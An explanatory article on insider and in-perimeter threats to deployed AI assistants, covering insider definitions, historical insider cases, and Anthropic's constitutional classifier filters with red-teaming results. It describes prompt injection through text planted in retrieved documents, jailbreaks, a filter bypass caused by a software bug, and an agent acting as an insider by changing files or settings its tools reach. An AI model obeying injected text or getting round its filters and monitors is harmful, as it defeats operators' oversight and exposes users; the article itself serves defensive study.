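# Insider and in-perimeter threats to deployed AI systems, and the limits of input filtering

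## Who counts as an insider to a deployed AI system?

A deployed AI system is an AI model together with the software and people that put it to use. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to answer questions, write and follow instructions. On its own, the model only turns text into text. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of threats to such systems, counts everything a company adds around the model as part of the system, including the user interface, the databases, and the modules that process inputs and outputs. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) also includes the human operators.

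Much of the protection around deployed AI systems consists of filters, programs that screen what users type and what the model answers. Developers design them mainly to guard against outsiders. Governments and companies have long used the term "insider threat" for harm caused by people who already hold a badge, a password or a contract. An AI assistant also has insiders, both among its users and among the people who run it. How much the filters affect each of them depends on the route their requests take through the system.

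### The path of one request

A hypothetical firm has 5,000 staff, who send the company assistant 50,000 requests a day. The firm rents the model from a developer. A buyer in the purchasing department asks the assistant to compare three suppliers' offers and write to the cheapest.

When a user logs in, the system identifies her account and which files and tools it may use. Every later step relies on that login, even when someone else is at her keyboard.

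Her request then reaches the input filter, a program that inspects requests and may block them before the model answers. In Microsoft's Azure cloud service, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) check both the request and the answer for particular kinds of harmful content. A question about supplier prices is not one of those kinds, so the filter lets it through.

Next, software joins her words to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator, here the firm, gives the model before any user writes to it. These might tell the model to stick to questions about work and to keep salaries confidential. The model follows such instructions because of its training, but nothing forces it to. Natanzi and Tang group system prompts with training a model to refuse, as controls that improve behaviour but "remain statistical".

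The offers are in the firm's files, so the assistant has to find them and add the relevant passages to the model's input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Products differ in when they do this. By Microsoft's description, its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, searches the organisation's own data before the model answers and runs further searches afterwards. An agent, meaning an AI model that uses tools to do things such as run commands, read files or send messages, may search, act and read the result many times for a single request.

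The more a system fetches on its own, the less of the model's input a filter on user messages can cover. In a plain chatbot, as Moia and colleagues point out, the user fully controls what the model receives. In an application with a built-in model, other software composes the query, and an agent decides which tools to call and which databases to query.

The model receives the buyer's question, the firm's instructions and the suppliers' documents as one stretch of ordinary language. Natanzi and Tang trace many attacks to this, because the same kind of text serves as data, instructions and policy, and labelling them creates no hard boundary. In a prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. A supplier who hid such text in an offer would reach the firm's model without logging in.

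An output filter then checks the answer. Copilot's output checks cover security, compliance, privacy and what Microsoft calls responsible AI. But checking the wording of an answer can't stop an email that the assistant has already sent, so Natanzi and Tang want a separate control at the point of action. For example, the model may propose a database query, but ordinary code decides whether to run it.

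Finally, Microsoft logs Copilot Chat interactions for audits and for searches in legal cases. Natanzi and Tang recommend that operators record much more, including which documents the system retrieved, what it passed to each tool, who approved what, and which version of the model was running. If the log held only the question and the answer, an investigator could trace a bad email to the buyer but not to the supplier whose text caused it.

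### Insiders and in-perimeter attackers

Official definitions of an insider come mostly from the United States government. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, collects the main ones. In 2012 the National Insider Threat Task Force, a federal body, described the threat that an insider will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. The memorandum reduces these definitions to two elements: authorised access to something that matters, and an action that can do damage, intended or not. Applied outside national security, the same elements define an insider as a person or program that does harm, on purpose or not, through access that an organisation legitimately granted.

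An insider threat therefore need not be malicious. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guidance page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also covers negligent employees who know a rule and ignore it, and employees who accidentally send a confidential file to the wrong address. It also includes insiders who collude with an outside criminal, and third parties such as contractors and vendors. At the invented firm, an administrator who lets the assistant search every shared drive, to avoid spending a week sorting out permissions, could do as much damage as a thief.

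Official definitions of an insider differ, and some of the differences matter for AI systems. CISA counts any person who "has or had" authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. By that definition, an engineer who left last year is still an insider, and she may remember the weaknesses of the filter she built. One definition of *insider* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is narrower. It requires an entity inside the security perimeter to use its access in a way that those who granted it did not approve. An employee who opens a colleague's file out of curiosity therefore counts even if no harm results, while one who leaks data by following a badly written but approved procedure does not.

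That definition also uses the word "entity", which could include software. The other two in the glossary use "any person", as do most of the government frameworks that Pistillo and colleagues reviewed. CISA's September 2026 revision of its insider guide covers AI as a means of deceiving employees but does not cover AI agents as possible insiders, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026).

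An in-perimeter attacker is anyone who attacks from inside the trusted boundary, however they got there. This includes a dishonest employee, an outsider who has stolen an employee's password, and an outsider who has planted text in a document that the assistant will read. The password thief is not an insider under the two-element test, because nobody authorised him. The security industry uses the term more loosely. For example, a security adviser quoted by SecureWorld treats compromised accounts as one of three kinds of insider incident, along with malicious and negligent ones.

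The definition is loose for a practical reason. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* observes that an attacker with stolen credentials may still appear to be a legitimate user. The request arrives under the same name and with the same permissions, so the assistant handles it in the same way. The difference between a credential thief and a dishonest employee matters for prevention, because a stronger login can keep out only the thief, and careful hiring only the employee. Some insiders, like the person with the misaddressed file, are not attackers.

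### Eight positions around one assistant

Natanzi and Tang classify attackers by what they can access. They recommend refusal training, rate limits, output filtering, abuse monitoring and prompt-injection detectors against members of the public who can only send prompts. An "insider or operator" has privileged access to logs, prompts, data stores or deployment settings. Their recommended measures against insiders are audit logs, access control, approval procedures, cryptographic key management and separation of duties (nobody may both propose and approve a sensitive action), and do not include filters.

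Their insider category is broad, however, and the people in it have quite different powers. The table below separates them for a typical arrangement in which a developer supplies the model and a firm operates the assistant. The table refers to model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters.

| Position | Safeguards it meets | What it can avoid or change |
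|---|---|---|
| Anonymous user of a public assistant | Input filter, system prompt, the model's training to refuse, output filter, request limits, log | Changes nothing; can reword a request, or return under another name |
| Vetted customer | Identity check, contract, login, log, and whichever filters remain on | Can adjust filter settings within the supplier's limits; with special permission, can work without some filters |
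| Employee using the company assistant | Login, both filters, file permissions, log | Changes nothing, but file permissions are no obstacle to material that the job requires |
| Author of an internal document | Login to the document store, any scan of stored documents, output filter, limits on tools | Avoids an input filter that inspects only what users type; the log may name the reader and not the author |
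| Operator who edits the system prompt | Login, approval of changes and an audit log where the firm has them, the supplier's fixed filters | Can rewrite the system prompt, add documents and tools, loosen filter settings, and sometimes alter what the log keeps |
| Developer staff with access to weights | Staff vetting, access controls, second approvals, monitoring of internal systems | Can avoid the whole request path by running a copy of the weights elsewhere |
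| Contractor or cloud provider | Contract terms, limits on its accounts, audits of administrators' actions | With administrator rights over the machines, may reach stored prompts, logs or weights without sending a request |
| The agent itself | Tool permissions, a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running code), human approval, log | Acts after the input filter has done its work; can change any file, memory or setting that its tools can write to |

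The threat in the employee's row is easy to underrate because the employee doesn't evade any safeguard. The login is genuine, the request contains no subject that the filter blocks, and the employee is allowed to read the files. The firm can therefore lose its price list to a competitor even when every safeguard works as designed.

Whether a customer counts as an insider depends largely on the supplier's rules. According to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, as of February 2025 customers could configure the filters on both requests and answers, but only customers Microsoft had approved could turn them off. Permission to turn the filters off is a filter exemption.

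A person's row can depend on where the model runs. According to Moia and colleagues, a company may run a model on its own premises, in a cloud, on users' devices or in some mixture of these. If the invented firm stopped renting and installed a model on its own machines, its system administrators would hold the weights and pose the same risks as the developer's staff. In a small company, one person may occupy three or four rows at once. Attackers can also move between rows over time. Natanzi and Tang describe an outsider who begins as an ordinary user, plants text on a public page, waits for an assistant to retrieve it, and uses the assistant's resulting behaviour to gain further access.

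### Ten requests in 50,000

At the firm, two dishonest employees send ten of the day's 50,000 requests. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful before anyone applies a detector. Here it is 0.02 per cent of requests (one in 5,000) but 0.04 per cent of people (two in 5,000), so it matters whether a detector judges single requests or whole accounts.

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. At this firm, a rate of one per cent would produce about 500 false alarms a day, or fifty for every dishonest request caught, even if the detector caught all ten. In SecureWorld's report, the chief executive of a security-training company describes the search for insiders as looking for "needles in boxes of needles", because everyone being monitored is an authorised user at work.

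Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access that its task needs. The buyer's assistant could read purchasing files and draft emails, but have no way of opening the payroll. The payroll would then be safe from the buyer whether or not she is honest, so nobody would have to guess. Least privilege can't protect the purchasing files from her this way, because she needs them to do her job.

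Defence in depth is the use of several safeguards in the hope that one stops what another misses. Natanzi and Tang make it their core design principle, and would combine statistical safeguards such as filters with fixed limits that ordinary code enforces, such as a list of permitted network destinations or required human approval for irreversible steps. They concede that current defences "rarely compose", meaning that a document filter, a safety classifier and a set of tool rules may each perform well alone and still fail against an attacker who works through them in sequence. An operator may not need to defeat each one separately if the same administrator account controls the settings of all three.

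## How have insiders defeated security before?

Banks, armies and intelligence agencies had to guard valuable things against their own staff long before AI assistants existed. Most keep their failures secret, so the public evidence comes mainly from court cases, official inquiries and the work of a few researchers.

### Cash machines in Britain

In the 1980s and early 1990s, British banks insisted that their cash machines could not be at fault. When customers complained of withdrawals they had never made, the banks said the customers were lying or mistaken, or that a relative had robbed them. In 1992 hundreds of customers took the banks to the High Court, and their side brought in Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, as an expert. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) reports what he learned from interviewing former bank employees and criminals and from analysing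 victims' statements. *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (Anderson, 2015), a set of slides from a later talk, describes the case as 2,000 people suing 13 banks for £2 million in refunds.

Most banks used a secret key to derive each customer's four-digit cash machine PIN from the account number, so anyone who learned the key could work out customers' PINs. The standard way to protect the key was to keep it in a security module, essentially a computer in a safe, where the bank's own programmers could not see it. The original goal was to prevent systematic fraud unless at least two members of staff colluded.

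Many of the thieves Anderson describes did not need the key. A bank clerk issued an extra card for the account of a woman in Hastings and used it to make 43 withdrawals of £200. The bank did not believe her when she complained, and it found the thief only because he felt guilty and confessed. A maintenance engineer in Scotland collected customers' details from a machine he serviced and stole from their accounts.

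The best evidence about procedures comes from a bank where several departments enforced dual control over unissued cards and PINs in the branches. No employee could handle them alone, and thefts stayed low. Then a protégé of the deputy managing director sent round a circular abolishing dual control to cut costs, and losses increased tenfold. Managers in the affected departments kept quiet to protect their careers. This is a single case, and Anderson doesn't name the bank or give the sums. But he mentions no other change at the time, so the circular probably caused the increase.

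Banks in English-speaking countries dismissed about one per cent of their staff each year for disciplinary reasons, often for petty theft. At a bank with 50,000 employees, that is about 500 people a year, or two per working day. Anderson also suggested that a bank of that size might see roughly two thefts of cards and PINs a day if it issued them through branches. This is a rough guess, because the dismissals include people who had not stolen cards and leave out thieves who kept their jobs.

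The flaws that most worried the makers of encryption equipment caused few of the losses. Anderson lists many such flaws, but only two cost anyone money, and he thought both could just as easily count as bad implementation. Outsiders also stole without breaking codes. Thieves who intercepted cards in the post accounted for about 30 per cent of British payment card losses. In Anderson's survey, both insiders and outsiders mostly exploited careless administration. He gives no totals for thefts by staff and by strangers, so we can't tell from the survey whether insiders took more.

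He blamed the designers' assumptions about the attacker. Companies had brought in cryptographers from government in the 1970s, and these cryptographers assumed that the enemy would have the skills of a foreign intelligence service. The banks also wrongly took disputed withdrawals near a customer's home as a sign that the customer had been careless, because they expected a computer fault to scatter such withdrawals across the country. But a dishonest clerk at the local branch would also steal near the customer's home, so thefts by staff made the banks more confident in their systems.

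### Trusted people and missed warnings

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) later drew on cases from a much wider range of organisations, involving spies, soldiers, bodyguards, banks and casinos, to warn managers of nuclear sites. It gives ten lessons, most of them worded as assumptions that managers should not make. Bunn and Sagan chose the cases to illustrate these lessons, so the guide is better evidence of how defences fail than of how often they fail.

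Bunn and Sagan's first lesson is that managers tend to think of insiders as a problem for other organisations. In 1984 the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, ordered an assault on Sikh separatists who had occupied the Golden Temple in Amritsar. After death threats, officials strengthened the guard at her residence against attack from outside. Some also proposed moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. She refused because removing them would have undermined her claim to lead a secular government. Two of them, including her personal favourite, killed her that October. Guards also committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts in a database of crimes at guarded non-nuclear sites that Bunn and Sagan cite, which is one reason Sagan has argued that adding guards can reduce security.

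A background check can't catch someone who turns to crime after years in the job. Leonid Smirnov had worked for many years at a Russian nuclear plant when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. A check also doesn't help when criminals force an honest employee to cooperate. The vault at the Northern Bank in Belfast opened only if two managers worked together. Anderson had given a similar control, the shared keys of a branch safe, as an example of one that bankers respected because it protected each keyholder's family from kidnappers. But in 2004 thieves kidnapped the families of two Northern Bank managers and left with £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers as a willing participant, and he was acquitted.

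The Northern Bank managers acted together under duress, but insiders also conspire by choice. In one database that Bunn and Sagan consulted, about a tenth of the crimes involved more than one insider. In a survey of nuclear security experts, most rated a single insider as a highly credible threat, but none rated a group of insiders that way. A rule that requires two people's approval works only if at least one of them is neither corrupt nor frightened.

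Organizations can fail to act on even obvious warnings. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, spent years defending suicide bombers in front of colleagues and superiors before he killed thirteen people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. Removing an officer was slow and laborious, and his colleagues knew that he would soon transfer and become someone else's responsibility. Each base kept detailed files on his conduct, but the army destroyed them when he moved on, and the evaluations that followed him were all positive. Two offices of a counterterrorism task force knew about his emails to a foreign terrorist, and each believed that the other was watching him.

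The anthrax letters of 2001 are a more contested case. Someone posted at least five letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory. Bunn and Sagan accept this as the best reading of the evidence. They use the case to argue that an insider can do terrible harm without intending to, because Ivins seems to have wanted to revive interest in anthrax defence and in a vaccine he had worked on. They admit that his judgement was so poor that "nonmalicious" barely fits.

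The FBI's conclusion remains in dispute. Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before any trial, and some of his colleagues never believed he was guilty. In 2011 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from. But there were warning signs about Ivins whether or not he sent the letters. A panel of behavioural experts that read his psychiatric records after his death reported that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance, and that the army could have learned of it had anyone followed it up. The panel had the advantage of knowing whom the FBI suspected, but the army's vetting process had not looked at the psychiatric records, which were the most relevant file.

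### Four insiders' routes

Robert Hanssen worked in counterintelligence at the FBI, the part of the bureau that hunts for spies. He sold secrets to Moscow from 1979 until his arrest in 2001, with some long breaks. He could search the bureau's database for signs that anyone suspected him, change how he met his Russian contacts when he felt at risk, and avoid postings that required a lie detector test. A test might not have stopped him, since the CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed one while spying for Moscow. For a time, the FBI's search for the spy focused on an innocent CIA officer. Bunn and Sagan conclude that the people who know most about an organisation's defences against insiders need especially close supervision.

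As Pistillo and colleagues note, Edward Snowden had access to classified information as a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). He worked as a system administrator, and in 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. The agency vetted its staff and restricted each secret to those who needed to read it, but such restrictions do little to constrain an administrator, who maintains the systems that hold the files. How many documents he took and whether he also used colleagues' passwords are still disputed. The NSA's director soon announced that some administrators' tasks would require two people, which suggests the agency thought this control had been missing.

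Administrators can also lock an organisation out of its own systems. Terry Childs, the principal network engineer for San Francisco's telecommunications department, had legitimate control of the city's fibre-optic network and denied the city administrative control over parts of it. He needed his access rights to do his job, but the city had no quick way to revoke them without his help.

Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, had earlier worked in the offices that process and check trades, and his main advantage was knowing what the bank's checks would detect. The bank limited each trader's risk and had staff who checked for irregularities, but Kerviel used fictitious trades to make his real bets look balanced. By the bank's later account, its checks produced dozens of alerts, but staff generally accepted his explanations. In January 2008 the bank announced that closing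 his unauthorised bets had cost it €4.9 billion. Kerviel has always said that his superiors knew and tolerated what he was doing. In 2016 a French court of appeal found that the bank's failings had contributed to the loss, and cut the damages he owed to €1 million.

The people who took over Twitter accounts in July 2020 were outsiders. They telephoned employees, claimed to work in the company's IT department, and persuaded four of them, according to Alicyn Cooley's account of the official inquiry. Twitter's internal tools for managing accounts could be used to take over any account on the service. New York's financial regulator investigated because the hijacked accounts included those of cryptocurrency companies. Epstein Becker Green's *Cybersecurity Lessons from the Twitter Hack* describes the regulator's finding that Twitter's safeguards were inadequate. One of the regulator's criticisms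 was that too many staff could use the tools. Press reports at the time put the number at more than a thousand employees and contractors.

Because so many people had the same access, the attackers needed only a few who would believe a caller, and any one of the right logins would open the tools. Law Street Media's *N.Y. Department of Financial Services Releases Report On High-Profile Twitter Hack* quotes the regulator's surprise at how easily this happened to a $37 billion company. The thieves controlled the accounts of politicians and celebrities but collected only about $118,000 in bitcoin. The tools would have allowed much worse, and the damage stayed small because of what the thieves chose to do with the accounts.

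### Counting insider incidents

The *2026 DBIR* (2026), the Data Breach Investigations Report from the telecommunications company Verizon, is one of the best-known annual counts of breaches and covers more than 22,000 of them. People inside the organisation were involved in 12 per cent, down from 18 per cent a year earlier. Of these insiders, 75 per cent were ordinary users and 19 per cent were system administrators. Many had only made a mistake or taken an unapproved shortcut. Deliberate abuse is much rarer. "Privilege misuse", Verizon's category for people who use legitimate access in ways they shouldn't, accounted for 3 per cent of breaches, down from 7 per cent in 2025 and 8 per cent in 2024, according to the executive summary. Even that category includes people who email company files to a personal account to work from home.

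The drop in the insider share from 18 to 12 per cent may largely reflect a change in the data. For the 2026 edition, Verizon collected much more bulk data on extortion and espionage campaigns, which are mostly the work of outsiders. It identified the type of actor in 22,345 breaches, of which insiders accounted for 12 per cent, or about 2,700. With about 7,400 fewer outside attacks in the data, those 2,700 would have made up 18 per cent. The insider share can therefore fall even if the number of insider breaches stays the same or rises.

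The figure also depends on how insiders are defined. Verizon counts former employees as external, whereas CISA's definition of an insider includes them. An engineer who returned after her dismissal and used a password that still worked would be an outsider in Verizon's count but an insider under CISA's definition. Verizon also doesn't count a business partner as an actor if an attacker merely used the partner's access. That rule would attribute the Twitter attack to outsiders, even though the attack depended on employees' accounts.

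Some insiders are never found because their activity looks like ordinary work. Verizon recommends reviewing the recent activity of people with sensitive access when they leave, a check that has uncovered numerous breaches in its data. Organisations without such a check probably report fewer insiders than they have. A similar gap is opening around AI tools. By 2025, sending data to unauthorised AI services had become the third most common of the harmless-looking policy violations that leak-detection software recorded, and the data was most often source code. Companies that don't run such software have no comparable record.

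Anderson's cash machine figures show how far an official count can be from the truth when the organisation doing the counting doesn't want to know it. In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million cash machine transactions made each day, or one in 1.5 million. Under pressure from the lawsuit, the official figure rose to one in 250,000, then one in 100,000, then one in 34,000. Anderson's own guess was one in 10,000. These figures cover errors of all kinds, not only thefts by staff, but turning complainants away hid both. It also left the banks without central records of complaints, so they couldn't look for patterns of fraud.

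Collections of detailed cases have a different bias, because they include a case only after someone has noticed the harm, identified a culprit and usually called in the authorities. The best-known collection is at CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (2006) grew out of a study of insider cases with the US Secret Service, a law enforcement agency. If a bank quietly dismisses a clerk for theft, the case won't appear in such a collection. Hanssen would have been missing from any collection made before 2001, when he was caught.

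In a study of computer sabotage by insiders, CERT researchers found that 97 per cent of the saboteurs had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand, and that 92 per cent of the attacks followed a bad event at work such as a dismissal or demotion. Bunn and Sagan use these figures to argue that managers should heed warnings and treat staff decently. That is sensible advice, but the 97 per cent covers only known saboteurs, and the study doesn't show how many worrying employees never harmed anyone. Angry people who have just lost their jobs are also easy to suspect, so saboteurs without a visible grievance may be under-represented.

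At the other extreme, Bunn and Sagan report that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They infer that insiders were also behind the remaining thefts, because nobody noticed the material leaving. That is plausible for a heavily guarded site, where a stranger would have trouble getting in. It also suggests that insiders cause a larger share of losses at places that are better at keeping strangers out, so no single percentage will apply everywhere. Outsiders dominate Verizon's data because the data come from organisations that anyone in the world can attack over the internet.

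### Failures that recur

In most of these cases a suitable control existed, but everyday work had weakened it. Two bank officials were supposed to install the key in a cash machine, each typing in one part so that neither knew the whole. Branch managers often gave both parts to the maintenance engineer because they disliked waiting while he worked. At a Russian nuclear institute that Bunn visited in the mid-2000s, staff leaving the vault passed through two radiation detectors. The site switched off the more sensitive one every Thursday because fumes from the building next door set it off, so anyone who worked there would have known which day to choose for a theft.

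People who follow security rules lose time to them every day and rarely see any benefit. Anderson thought busy staff would strictly follow only the controls whose purpose they could see. Bunn and Sagan would abolish pointless rules because they teach employees to ignore the useful ones. They quote one security expert's estimate, which is hard to test, that at least 30 per cent of the security rules in any large organisation are useless or harmful.

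Alarms often went off without anyone acting on them. The banks' security modules could warn that a programmer was tampering with them, but few banks had written the software to pass the warning on. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters crossed four fences at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, and reached the wall of a building full of weapons-grade uranium. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, the cameras for checking alarms had been broken for months, and the guards had largely stopped looking. The protesters were outsiders who got lucky, but an employee could have known about the cameras in advance.

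Test scores and seals can make an organisation's defences look stronger than they are. For years the guards at Y-12 scored "outstanding" in mock attacks, and their employer earned $2.2 million in bonuses. An official inspection in 2004 found that the employer's managers had told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the mock attackers would target. A separate study examined 120 types of seal that organisations use to show whether anyone has opened a container. Its testers defeated every one without detection, in about five minutes on average. A good test score or an untouched seal is therefore weak evidence of security against someone who knows when the test will take place or how the seal works.

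Bunn and Sagan's last lesson concerns what happens after prevention fails. Organisations that promise the public perfect safety find it awkward to rehearse for a disaster. In 2010 the Japanese prefecture of Niigata planned a drill for a nuclear accident caused by an earthquake. The national nuclear safety agency advised that this would alarm residents, so the prefecture rehearsed for heavy snow instead. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to the meltdowns at Fukushima, whose operator had written in its plan that a severe accident was practically unthinkable. Fukushima involved no insider, but a bank that insists its machines can't be wrong has the same difficulty preparing for a dishonest clerk.

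## How well do input filters stop outsiders?

The designers of Britain's cash machines prepared for attacks by skilled outsiders, and the developers of AI filters mostly do the same. The banks denied that anyone had breached the machines' security, but some AI developers pay outsiders to attack their filters, then publish figures on how well the filters stop them.

Many of these figures come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They concern jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model gives help it would normally refuse. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the harmful questions in a subject. Making a biological weapon takes many difficult steps, and someone without expertise would need reliable help with nearly all of them, so a single answer would be of little use.

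### From a written list to a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described Anthropic's first filters of this kind, which were meant to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-English list of content to allow and content to block. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining school chemistry and naming common medicines, and the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals. Without the allowed list, the filter would block far too many harmless chemistry questions.

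A classifier learns from examples, so the researchers generated them from the list. They had a language model without the usual training to refuse write questions under every heading, followed by harmful and harmless answers. Software then translated and reworded these texts and combined them with known jailbreaks, so that the training data would include the same content in many forms. The researchers added ordinary harmless text and used the whole collection to further train two existing language models, one to classify requests and the other to classify answers. When a new danger appears, the developer can add a line to the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

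A trained classifier scores each text by how likely it is to be harmful, and the system blocks texts that score above a threshold the developer chooses. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100,000 harmless requests and 100 attacks reach a filter. With a high threshold, it might block 80 of the attacks and 50 of the harmless requests. With a lower one, it might block 95 attacks but also 500 harmless requests. For any classifier that makes mistakes, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, though better training can reduce both.

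Researchers compare two classifiers fairly by holding one error rate fixed and measuring the other. Anthropic's researchers usually set the threshold so that a classifier refuses 0.1 per cent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then count the attacks it misses.

The best-known results for the first filters come from two different versions. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get it to answer ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions did. A later, more practical version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7 per cent more computation. In automated tests, the model refused over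 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts with this version, against 14 per cent without filters. The human testing of the prototype is not evidence that the more practical version works equally well.

One tester's apparent universal jailbreak of the prototype resulted from an error in the surrounding software, which briefly kept releasing text after the classifier had flagged it. A filter's strength therefore depends partly on the people who install and maintain it.

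### How the 2026 filter works

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried to make Anthropic's filters stronger and cheaper to run. They first attacked the earlier design and found that judging an answer without seeing the question was a weakness. An answer such as "Yes, but double the second amount" is fine if the question is about baking bread, but could be harmful if it is about something else.

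The first change was an exchange classifier, a filter that judges the model's answer together with the request that produced it. It reads the request first and can block it. If it lets the request through, it reads the answer in small batches as the model writes it, and can stop the answer at any point. This needed about 50 per cent more computation than the old pair of classifiers, because a larger model now had to read all the answers.

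To reduce computation, the researchers used a two-stage cascade. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't annoy a user, so the small classifier can flag about a tenth of all traffic. The cascade used less than a fifth of the computation of the single exchange classifier, though much of that saving came from a newer, more efficient second-stage model.

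The last change was to replace the small classifier with something cheaper still. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which carry information about what the text means. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability of harm:

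*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

In this formula, *a* stands for the activations, *w* for the weights and *b* for a constant, while σ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The guarded model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 3, a family of models from Google. A probe on a large Gemma model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas a small separate classifier would need about eight billion.

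Training the probe was difficult because each example has one label for the whole conversation, while the probe has to score the answer as it is generated. A harmful answer may open with an innocent paragraph, and penalizing the probe for scoring that paragraph as harmless would train it to flag innocent openings. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the points where the probe's score for harm was highest. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger it.

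On about 7,000 exchanges saved from earlier red-teaming, the probe missed only slightly more attacks than the best separate classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Using both worked better than using either alone or pairing two separate classifiers, because the probe's mistakes overlapped less with the classifier's. This is defence in depth, with some evidence that the layers differ. The researchers chose the weights for the two scores using the same data they tested the combination on, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights worked almost as well.

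In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5 per cent of it to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier, weighted 55 to 45. When Anthropic tried this on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests. If the invented firm's 50,000 daily requests resembled that traffic, about 2,750 would go to the second stage and 25 would be blocked.

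### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

For each design, Anthropic paid red-teamers to get answers to eight forbidden questions. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Cunningham and colleagues report these results:

| Design | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Computation (old design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
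|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost savings are large and easy to measure. The security gains are much less certain, because the testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the old design's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four, so finding two is unremarkable. If the exchange classifier were no better than the old design, and every query had the same small chance of success, a result at least this favourable would still occur about a quarter of the time (a one-sided p-value of 0.25). The same calculation gives 0.11 for the cascade and 0.15 for the final system. All three values are above 0.05, the conventional threshold for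 treating a difference as more than luck.

The evidence is stronger when the three newer designs are pooled, since all of them read the request and the answer together. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to these designs, compared with 13 in 695,000 to the old one (p-value about 0.045). This p-value probably overstates the evidence, because one tester can send thousands of related queries, so the queries are not independent. Testers who use automated tools also lower the rate per query without the filter being any stronger.

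The conditions also changed between campaigns. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and showed the testers how it would score their answers. Most of these changes should have helped the attackers and made the later designs look weaker than they were. But the new questions could have been harder to get the model to answer, and nobody can separate these effects afterwards.

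The time the attacks took is a second kind of evidence. Four attacks on the old design got the model to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model, and the testers estimated that these took 27 hours each on average. Testers found one such attack on the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found one on the cascade or on the final system, which was tested for an estimated 1,736 hours. The one high-risk vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find.

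Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the cascade, but according to a footnote, experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's result therefore reflected who took part and what tools they had, as well as the strength of the filter. The same caution applies to the final system, for which Cunningham and colleagues report no comparable expert attack.

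Some successful attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of the kind that had worked on the old design on a set of very hard science questions. The model's score fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent under one attack and to 49 per cent under the other. Because the drop varied so much, the researchers expect that attackers could find versions that weaken the model less.

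### Who pays for the false alarms?

Anthropic credits its new system with cutting refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. Most of that improvement came from something other than exchange classifiers and probes, probably better training and settings, because the old design refused only 0.073 per cent of real traffic when the researchers rebuilt it for comparison. The final system refuses slightly more than the cascade did.

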